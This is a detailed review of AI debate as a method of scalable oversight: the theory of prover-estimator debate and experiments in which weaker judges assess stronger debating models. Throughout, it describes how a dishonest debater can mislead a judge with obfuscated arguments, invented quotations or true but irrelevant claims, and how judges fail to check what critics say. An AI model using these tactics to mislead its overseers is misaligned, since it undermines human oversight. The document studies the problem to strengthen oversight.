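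Suppose the rewards are set for ρ = 1.5, and Alice's only argument is a chain of 1,024 steps that must all be correct. She knows they all are. A dishonest Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and spreads his doubt evenly, so that each final step gets 99.9%. Alice correctly says that this is too low and gains 0.001. With a stable argument, she would have earned at least 0.012. An honest debater with a fragile argument therefore does hardly better than a dishonest one with an obfuscated argument.

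Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish the two, and they would rather reject a true argument than accept a false one. In training, Alice should learn to look for a stable way to make her case, but sometimes there won't be one. A mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong, and a misplaced comma in a contract or law has cost companies and governments millions. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters write machine-checkable proofs in the language Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for less exact claims, but this wouldn't help with contracts.

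### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts:

- **An honest Alice can win.** If she can correctly answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, however powerful Bob is.
- **An honest Bob can hold a liar back.** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, not too much larger than Alice, who limits her average payoff to at most the share of questions she answers correctly times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small margin η. This holds even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can answer the subclaims.

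If training reaches a point where Alice does as well as she can against a Bob who adapts to her, she correctly answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. With ε = 1%, she correctly answers more than 95%.

The conditions for this are strict. With three subclaims at each split, ten levels and ρ = 1.5, Alice must have a stable argument she fully understands on about 99.99% of questions. Bob may also have to be very large. Ignoring constant factors, the size he needs is at most *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η², where *q* is the number of subclaims per split and *n* is the length of the question. In the same example, this limit is more than ten trillion times *n*. A much smaller Bob may be enough, but "not too much larger" refers to how his size grows, so it is little guide to the size he needs in a particular case.

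The factor 2^(3*q*) grows quickly with the number of subclaims. It is 64 for two subclaims, 512 for three and over a billion for ten. This is a problem because a claim needs several overlapping pieces of support to be stable.

The proof also doesn't show how to train this Bob. In the proof, Bob is constructed by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate would be useful. Ordinary training would have to find him some other way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the mistake, and the results here come from the corrected version of July 2026.

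The guarantee covers much the same arguments that Barnes and Christiano already thought a judge could trust. In the example with three subclaims, ten levels produce 59,049 final claims, and at least 1,024 of them must be wrong for the conclusion to be false. A critic who picked at random would find a wrong one about once in 58 tries. The advance is that nobody has to decide beforehand whether an argument is robust, since Alice earns little from one that isn't.

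### Does honest argument have the advantage?

The 2018 proposal treated the advantage of honesty as something to test. In the later results, that advantage depends on the argument being stable, and Irving stresses that Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims. Otherwise, she could rewrite almost any problem in a highly redundant algebraic form, and her argument would be stable but made up of subclaims she couldn't answer.

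In August 2026, Irving had a 90-minute debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long been pessimistic about controlling superhuman AI. They discussed scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't check directly. According to the record in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, the alignment of AI much more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. Their dispute is broader than whether honest debaters usually have the advantage. Someone could think they do and still doubt that any institution would use debate carefully enough, or think that obfuscation is a serious problem and expect researchers to find a way around it.

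There is little experimental evidence on how often obfuscated arguments would appear between AI models. Barnes and Christiano could construct them for all the physics questions they studied, but the debaters were people. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Irving thinks later experiments on scalable oversight were too weak to detect the problem, so their not finding it means little. He hopes to see more debates with human participants and more sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

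## Do extra turns help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

Researchers have used short stories to recreate the situation in the lamp example, where both debaters could see the switches and the judge could see none of them. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. A judge who hasn't read it then answers a question about it, relying on their arguments and whatever they quote. The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. One debater defends the right answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. Fiction works well here because general knowledge helps very little. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses this design.

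An extra turn can help a judge who can't see the evidence by bringing in a new passage or by commenting on passages already quoted, for example by pointing out that a character was joking. In the theory of revealed features, only new facts change the judge's view.

In most of these experiments, both sides write their opening speeches at the same time, so the first round consists of two turns, neither of which replies to the other. An opening speech for the rival answer is still a critique of the first answer, as "Bali" is of "Alaska", but not of the argument for it. Debaters first reply to each other's arguments in the second round, and they can't defend themselves against those replies until the third. Comparing one round with two therefore tests whether criticism helps the judge more than hearing both cases alone, but not whether a rebuttal to that criticism helps.

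### The null results of 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid experienced writers to argue for one answer each in up to 500 characters and to attach one to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, and they could also look at the story during that time. Workers who saw the excerpts without the arguments were the most accurate, and those who had only the story were the least accurate. Every debate lasted one round, so the experiment couldn't test whether extra turns help. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns, because its strength could lie in each side pointing out the faults in the other's case.

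In a follow-up six months later, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had new writers attack the existing arguments. Each side had two turns, so there were four in total, despite the title. The judges were the more accurate half of a pool of 32 people. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each, so this experiment did vary the length of the debate. Judges could also abstain. At first the payments made abstaining the better choice for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. In a comparison condition, judges saw the excerpts but none of the arguments.

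| What judges saw besides the story | Abstain if less sure than | Right, first verdict | Right, second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts only | 60% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Excerpts and arguments | 60% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Excerpts only | 75% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Excerpts and arguments | 75% | 60.6% | 64.7% |

With the lower threshold, the counter-arguments made almost no difference. With the higher one, the share of right answers rose by 4.1 points in the second round among judges who read the counter-arguments, and by 3.4 points among judges who saw only excerpts. Both groups had new excerpts and a second look at the story, so the counter-arguments themselves account for about 0.7 points. Among judges who read them, the share of wrong answers stayed at 13.3%, while the share of abstentions fell. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of either the arguments or the second round.

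These null results are reasonable evidence that a judge who has well-chosen excerpts and can search the story gains little from also reading two people's interpretations of the excerpts. The judges had room to improve, since at least a quarter of their verdicts were wrong answers or abstentions. But the results are weak evidence about a judge who can't see the story and depends on the debaters for every fact.

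The effect of the time limits is harder to assess. In pilots for the first experiment, accuracy was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the typical worker with arguments to read finished in under a minute. But reading a whole story would take about 20 minutes, so workers had to skim under all three limits. The second experiment allowed five minutes, but it had only 16 judges and could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

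### Hiding the whole story

Michael and colleagues gave the judge no direct access to the story. Their debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the judge knew to be word for word. One round could therefore reveal at most 1.8% of an average story.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models, which may invent quotations. A program labels a quotation as verified only if it exactly matches text in the story, and judges are told to trust only verified quotations. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, an earlier project used the same kind of label without limiting how much a debater could quote, and the amount quoted stayed roughly constant during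 training. A verified quotation may still not mean what the debater claims, or the next sentence in the story may contradict it.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win such debates. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge. The table compares debate with consultancy across the three studies.

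| Study | Debaters | Judges | Rounds | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Judge decides, 2.7 on average | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Judge decides, 3.8 on average | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 3, fixed | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 3, with a separate test of 1 to 6 | 76% | 54% |
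| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained Llama 3 | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 2, with a separate test of 1 | 77% | 68% |

Debate beat consultancy in four of the five rows, which the 2022 experiments gave no reason to expect. But Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges couldn't see the story, could question the debaters and could ask for more rounds, so longer debates are only one possible reason for the better result.

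The data can't show whether the extra rounds helped, because the judges chose when to stop. A judge who is still unsure asks for another round, so harder questions tend to get longer debates. Only about six of the 154 human debates ended in a wrong verdict after a single round, and we can't tell whether that error rate is high or low without knowing how often judges stopped after one round and were right.

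The judges' scores are more informative. On average, each round of a human debate added 0.09 to the logarithmic score for the right answer, more than the 0.05 penalty for continuing. When GPT-4 debated, the average gain per round rounded to 0.00. Both figures are averages over whole debates, so the last round may have added less than the first.

### Tests that changed the number of rounds

Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because a debater needs at least that many to criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third. They also tested debates of up to six rounds (twelve speeches) on 400 questions, using models as judges. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

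More rounds did help in consultancy, where no opponent challenges the consultant. A model acting as judge could question the consultant between speeches, and Khan and colleagues think the questions made the judge less inclined to agree. In debate, however, people who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than people who read a finished transcript.

Khan and colleagues infer from the flat results that the side with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. But the ratings used to choose each speech suggest the opposite. GPT-4-Turbo rated 16 drafts of each speech by how likely they were to win over the judge, and its ratings for the wrong side fell from round to round. Perhaps the results were flat because the weaker judges lost track of longer transcripts.

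Khan and colleagues never varied the number of rounds for human judges. In a survey of 16 of these judges, none said that they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. This is a reason to test extra rounds, but judges who want more argument may not become more accurate when they get it. The closest the study came to such a test was a pilot that varied the length of speeches, from about 100 words to more than 300. In every pilot, including this one, 86% to 92% of the verdicts after debates were right.

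Arnesen and colleagues more directly isolated the effect of replying. In what they call double consultancy, each side gives two speeches without seeing the other's, and the judge reads all four. Judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in ordinary debates, where the second speeches can answer the first. They also trained separate models for one-round debates, and the judge was just as accurate with these as with two rounds. Khan's team and Kenton and others (2024) had already seen the same pattern.

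Replies may matter more on hard questions. On questions where the debating model, before its final training, picked the right answer to defend, debate beat double consultancy by only 0.3 points. Where it picked the wrong one, the gap was 3.7 points. But the models in the two formats were also trained differently, so the replies may not be the cause.

Arnesen and colleagues suggest that replies had little effect either because the debaters didn't really refute each other or because the judge ignored it when they did. The first explanation is plausible for such a small model. In earlier debate projects at Anthropic, some models also failed to engage with their opponents. If that is the reason, a second round might help more with debaters as capable as today's. All these tests of debate length used model judges and models from 2024 or earlier, and none varied the number of rounds for human judges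 who couldn't see the story.

### New evidence or comments on old evidence?

One debate from Arnesen's experiment is about why a family in a story is travelling. The first debater argues that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character, Reba, on building up a community and having many children. The second argues that they want to make money, and quotes Grampa boasting of the hundred million dollars he made. In the second round, each accuses the other of misinterpreting the quotation. Each also adds a new quotation, but the second debater's is a complaint by Grampa about "these '23 models", which has little to do with why the family is travelling. The accusations don't help a judge who hasn't read the story to tell which reading is right.

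Human debaters used their later turns better than GPT-4 did. In each round of a human debate, the two sides together quoted 362 characters that the judge hadn't seen before, compared with 127 in GPT-4 debates. Only 3% of the text the humans quoted was repetition, compared with 35% for GPT-4. This fits with the judges' scores, which rose with each round of human debate but not with GPT-4. However, judges also rated the human debaters as better at answering their opponents, so new quotations may not be the whole explanation.

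Model judges seem to get most of their help from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and kept the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo became less accurate. It was more accurate with quotations alone than with both. The crowd workers of 2022 had also done best with excerpts alone. Arguments of any kind made it easier to defend the wrong answer. People may be similar to models here, since 81% of the human judges in the survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

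Khan and colleagues also read the debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater arguing for the right answer chose its quotations badly. Often it never quoted a sentence in the story that would have settled the question. Some debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

Better debaters would not necessarily need more turns. Both debaters know the full text of the story, and a 100-word speech has room for more than one short quotation. If one sentence settles the question, a perfect debater with the right answer would quote it in its opening speech. It would need a single reply, mainly if the other side quoted something misleading, because it can't know in advance which sentence it will have to put back into context. More rounds would help if the answer depended on more scattered passages than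 fit in one or two speeches. Although Michael and colleagues chose questions that required more than a sentence or two of context, human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

Experimenters can also ask debaters for new evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models argue about factual claims in front of judges who may have limited access to the evidence. In the second round, the models are told to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument and find sources that counter it. In the third, they are told only to answer any questions from the judge, and their answers need not add anything new.

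### Judges who lack expertise instead of a passage

The most recent large study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One question is whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides over three rounds, speaking simultaneously in each, with at most 100 words per speech. The study didn't hide a text from the judges, who lacked expertise in the subject but could have heard of it. They answered both before and after the debate.

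Among people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The size of the gain from debate is uncertain. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, one with other people and one with two AI models. Before the discussion, accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first of these groups and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, but neither gain was significant after correction for the number of tests. The main result, from people who judged alone, is the largest of the three gains and comes from the group with the lowest starting accuracy.

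The table compares the people who judged alone with models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
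| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

The contrast in the study's title is about improvement, but after the debate every model except the small Gemma was far more accurate than the people. Carro and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably included the facts, so debate gave them little new information. In Khan's experiment, the judge model lacked the story's facts and started near chance, so it had much more room to improve.

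Carro and colleagues instructed some judge models to hold a false general belief about the topic, so that they would start out wrong, and others to hold a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60% across both kinds of judge and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Some models can therefore correct a false belief after a debate. But the instructions told a judge both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reason. A model that kept its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

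People did much worse here than in Khan's experiment, where they were right 88% of the time. One likely reason is that the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up an alternative story. A layperson who hears two confident accounts of 1970s aviation policy faces a similar problem. Extra turns help little if they only add claims the judge can't check.

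Carro and colleagues kept the number of rounds fixed and asked judges for verdicts only before and after the whole debate. The human judges' gain could have come entirely from the first 200 words, before either side had answered the other, or from the replies. Asking the same judges for a verdict after each round, as in the second experiment of 2022, would have helped to show which.

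## Does a rebuttal help a judge who can see the problem and the answer?

A judge who can read the whole problem and the proposed answer doesn't depend on the debaters for facts. If the answer is a computer program, the judge could in principle find any bug alone, but may not have the time or skill. A critic can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge then only has to trace the program on that input.

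Before researchers tested critiques in debates of this kind, Saunders and others (2022) and McAleese and others (2024) showed that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and in code, as Elasky and colleagues recount. Saunders and others also found that larger models give answers that are harder to criticise but are better critics. However, critics sometimes invent problems, and a rebuttal gives the proposer a chance to show that those problems aren't real.

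### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

If a critique is easier to judge than an answer, and a comment on the critique is easier still, a weak judge should gain from every added level. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some people just answered the questions. Others read two people's answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, people also read two such critiques before answering.

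| Exam | Answering alone | After reading two answers | After also reading two critiques | Majority vote among critiques, similar total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

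Accuracy rose at every level, but someone who reads two answers and two critiques also benefits from four other people's work. The last column accounts for this by pooling critiques in a vote. The extra level beat the vote by only 1.6 percentage points on average, which is one question out of the 64 in each exam. In the two exams where Wen and colleagues added another level, that level beat the best vote by 3.9 and 2.6 points.

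The results were less consistent when people checked AI work on English and mathematics questions too hard for most of them. Averaged over two exams and two sizes of model, people were right 62.1% of the time after reading two AI answers and 64.5% after also reading two AI critiques. When they also read AI critiques of those critiques, they were right 64.1% of the time, and accuracy fell in three of the four combinations of exam and model size. There were too few questions for any of these differences to mean much.

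Wen and colleagues also used models as judges. When Qwen2.5 14B compared two answers or critiques, one right and one wrong, it reached the right answer 52% to 56% of the time at every level. Further critiques did not make it noticeably better at choosing. But no one in these experiments was trying to win, and a critic could accept or reject both sides, so the experiments don't show how a judge copes with a proposer defending its own answer.

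### Cutting three rounds to one

In debates, the proposer does have something to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine sets of questions, six of which gave the judge everything the debaters had. Those six covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one included images. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro defended assigned answers for three rounds, and four models acted as judges.

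On the text questions without hidden information, debate made little difference compared with letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate, while the gain for Gemini 1.0 Pro wasn't statistically significant. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect either. The one-round version had only the two simultaneous opening speeches, with no replies. But the full debates hardly helped, so shortening them couldn't do much harm.

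The way the judges decided may also have mattered, because a judge who doesn't work through a disputed claim has little use for a long exchange about it. By default, the judges gave a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. When Kenton and colleagues asked them to reason first in the 2024 study, accuracy fell or stayed about the same.

### One critique against a full debate

Elasky and colleagues compared debates of different lengths in a setting where debate sometimes helped a great deal. The proposer solves a problem, and the critic reads the solution, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons. The short version stops there, after two turns. The full debate has six turns, because each side then makes two more speeches, with both sides writing at the same time. Two other versions have no critic. In one, the judge sees only the answer, and in the other, a form of open consultancy,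 the proposer also makes speeches defending it.

The problems included 976 programming tasks, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must work out from examples how to transform a grid of coloured cells. In every pairing, the debaters solved more problems on their own than the judge did. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. A June 2026 update in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics, with more than 700 problems for each pairing.

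The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which is the average of separate scores for its verdicts on right answers and on wrong answers. This penalises a judge who accepts every answer. In the Opus pairing, such a judge would be correct about 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Answer and defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
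| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
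| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first three rows, the full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt. In ordinary accuracy, the gains in those rows were 11, 11 and 8 points. The other two code pairings showed no measurable gain.

The last two columns show that the extra speeches raised the score in four rows, by at most 0.019, and lowered it in four, by up to 0.050. With the simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing scored 0.847 on code with or without them. The speeches roughly doubled the text the models had to process after the answer, and raised the Opus pairing's cost per puzzle from $0.76 to $1.55.

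In mathematics, debate looks better when compared with consultancy than when compared with showing the judge only the answer. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a full debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The proposer's speeches in consultancy had made the judge more willing to accept wrong answers, and debate largely undid that harm. Of the three mathematics pairings, only the larger Qwen pairing did better with a critic than with the answer alone.

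Elasky and colleagues originally left mathematics out because a bad argument can still produce a correct final number. In one of their trial debates, the critic accepted the central claim of a solution without testing it, and the final number happened to be right, so the scoring would count the critic's approval as correct.

### Which judges gain from a critique

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a critique to help. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just repeating it.

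The debaters in all five code and logic pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them. Two of those pairings still gained nothing, so it isn't enough for the critic to have this advantage. In those two, the critic was little or no better than the judge. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly below its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic scored only 0.7 points above its judge.

A further test with the larger Qwen debaters supports the first condition. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with a 122B judge, the same size as the debaters. When the judges saw only the answer, the 122B judge scored 0.801 and the 35B judge scored 0.661. With one critique, they scored 0.847 and 0.846. The critique raised the 35B judge's score by 18.5 points and the 122B judge's by only 4.6, because the 122B judge could already find most of the flaws.

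For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judges had checked in at least 91% of these verdicts whenever a critic took part. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. Having a critic seems to have made these two judges less careful.

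With the extra speeches, the rates recovered to 31% and 53%. So the rebuttals may have prompted more checking, but the verdicts didn't improve. These rates are rough because each comes from 51 to 89 verdicts in the code pairings, and no person confirmed the classifications.

The June update casts doubt on how much even the better judges were checking. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's opinion without checking it. But critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, so a judge who checked everything would also do worse in those cases.

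If judges do mostly follow the critic, that habit partly explains why rebuttals showed no effect. A judge who has already adopted the critic's opinion won't learn much from the proposer's reply, however good it is.

It is also hard to separate the effects of the two conditions with only five code and logic pairings, because both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the other two. The critic and the judge always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots that a judge from another company would not have.

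### What was left for a rebuttal to fix

A rebuttal can help when the critic raises a false objection to a correct answer, but not when the critic agrees with a wrong one, because then neither side mentions the flaw. The table shows how often the critic made each mistake in the code and logic pairings, and how often the judge was wrong with and without the extra speeches.

| Debaters / judge | Critic wrongly agrees | Critic wrongly objects | Same verdict with and without extra speeches | Judge wrong after one critique | Judge wrong after full debate |
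|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 8.3% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 20.2% | 1.7% | 94.1% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 7.2% | 3.5% | 96.3% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 17.3% | 3.0% | 93.6% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 13.0% | 10.7% | 86.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

The Gemini critic raised one false objection in 120 puzzles, and the Opus critic raised two in 119. Perfect rebuttals to those objections would have corrected at most three verdicts. Most of the critics' mistakes were missed flaws, and for those a second critic would be more useful than a reply from the proposer.

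The critics could also agree, and did in 67% to 82% of the debates, depending on the pairing. The high agreement between long and short debates therefore includes many cases in which the two sides had nothing to dispute. In the three pairings that gained, the critic objected in 36, 25 and 221 debates, and the extra speeches changed 1, 7 and 36 verdicts. The speeches therefore changed the verdict in at most 3%, 28% and 16% of the disputed debates, since the judge sometimes changed its verdict even when both sides agreed. The changes went in both directions, and the error rates hardly changed.

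A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this setup is closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial, and chose it for a fair comparison with a consultant that also argues for its own answer. But their result therefore applies to critics that try to assess the answer correctly. A critic that had to object to every answer would raise many more false objections, and rebuttals would have more to correct.

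The smallest judge's results suggest what might happen then. Its critic wrongly objected to 10.7% of the programs, by far the highest rate, and the extra speeches changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the program to accepting it. The proposer's defence made the judge more lenient towards both good and bad programs, so it wrongly rejected 7.5% of the programs instead of 11.4%, but wrongly accepted 14.9% instead of 11.1%.

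Some later speeches did contain decisive new evidence. In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic used its last speech to point out that the program fails when the input is 0. The correct output is 1 and the program prints 4, though the critic wrongly said it prints 0. The judge replied that the code treats 0 as a special case and prints 1, but the code contains no such special case.

Even the larger Qwen judge sometimes invented evidence. In one debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it on the grounds that one line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, which the line just above prevents. Errors like this led Elasky and colleagues to try the simpler prompt, which left out the instruction to be so suspicious of the proposer.

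### When a counterexample settles the matter

Another of their programming tasks shows how a rebuttal can have nothing to add after one critique. The program has to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* connected points. Each point has a subtree made up of itself and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to a given total. If no such tree exists, the program should report that.

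The proposer's program tried to build a tree for any total from *n* upwards, as long as it wasn't too large. When the judge saw only the answer, it tried the examples from the task and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The top point's subtree contains all *n* points, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The judge then tried three points with a total of 3, and the program produced a tree even though the smallest possible total is 5.

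The proposer can't say anything to make that output right. If the critic had named an input on which the program works, the same kind of check would have shown that the objection was false. For a judge who can carry out such a check reliably, H(*a*, *c*, *r*) equals H(*a*, *c*) for every rebuttal *r*, so v(3) = v(2). This holds even if the answer is thousands of lines long, provided the judge can test each objection to it.

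A rebuttal can help more when an objection takes longer to check. In a task about a tournament, a critic traced the program by hand and concluded that it printed −1 instead of 3, because the critic had skipped a line that updates a running count. The proposer's rebuttal named the skipped line, but the critic repeated the calculation. A judge who could run the program wouldn't need the rebuttal, but for one who can only read it, the rebuttal identifies the one step of the critique that needs checking. This reverses the roles in cross-examination, since the proposer points to the faulty step.

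Critics raised false objections to 0.8–1.7% of the logic puzzles and 3.0–10.7% of the programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a wrong account of what a program does can easily look plausible, while the puzzle's examples quickly expose a wrong rule.

A counterexample also settles a dispute only if everyone agrees on the correct output. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, and an automated check found problems in 57% of them, most often ambiguous instructions. One task requires a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten dates, but the test checks for nine. If a critic points out that a program returning ten dates fails the test, the proposer can truthfully reply that the program follows the instructions, which gives the judge a reason to question the test.

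### Checking only a few claims

A judge who can check only a few claims may do worse than one who can't check any. In a small experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B held three-round debates on questions about three invented worlds. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of these worlds, but after the debate it could ask another model whether the descriptions supported particular statements.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge sided with the dishonest debater | 8B judge sided with the dishonest debater |
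|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but its original error rate would produce fewer than one mistake on average in that many debates.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from checks that wrongly counted against the honest side. For example, one description included a government paying a penalty but no mention of a dispute. When the judge asked whether the government had paid "without dispute", the answer was no. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting that debater more.

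With another turn, the honest debater might have corrected either kind of mistake by explaining that the confirmed statement was irrelevant or that the question was badly worded. But the judge did its checking after the last speech, when neither side could respond. The judge in this experiment couldn't see the evidence, but the same thing could happen to a judge who has a complete program and only enough time to test two inputs.

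### Criticism without a decisive test

For many kinds of criticism, no single check is enough to settle whether the criticism is right. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for weaknesses a scientific paper doesn't mention. Five critics examine the paper separately, each covering one area, such as experimental methods or fairness. When a critic raises a concern, another model answers on the paper's behalf, and the critic revises or withdraws the concern. A moderator then decides whether the concern is valid and may ask for up to two narrower concerns that follow from it. Finally, a panel reviews the remaining concerns.

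The researchers checked the system's results for 100 papers against known weaknesses, meaning those that reviewers or later papers had pointed out. Coverage is the share of known weaknesses that appear among the system's ten highest-ranked concerns, and precision is the share of its concerns that match a known weakness.

| Levels of follow-up concerns | Final panel | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
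| 0 | No | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| 1 | No | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| 1 | Yes | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| 2 | Yes | 37.4% | 22.1% |

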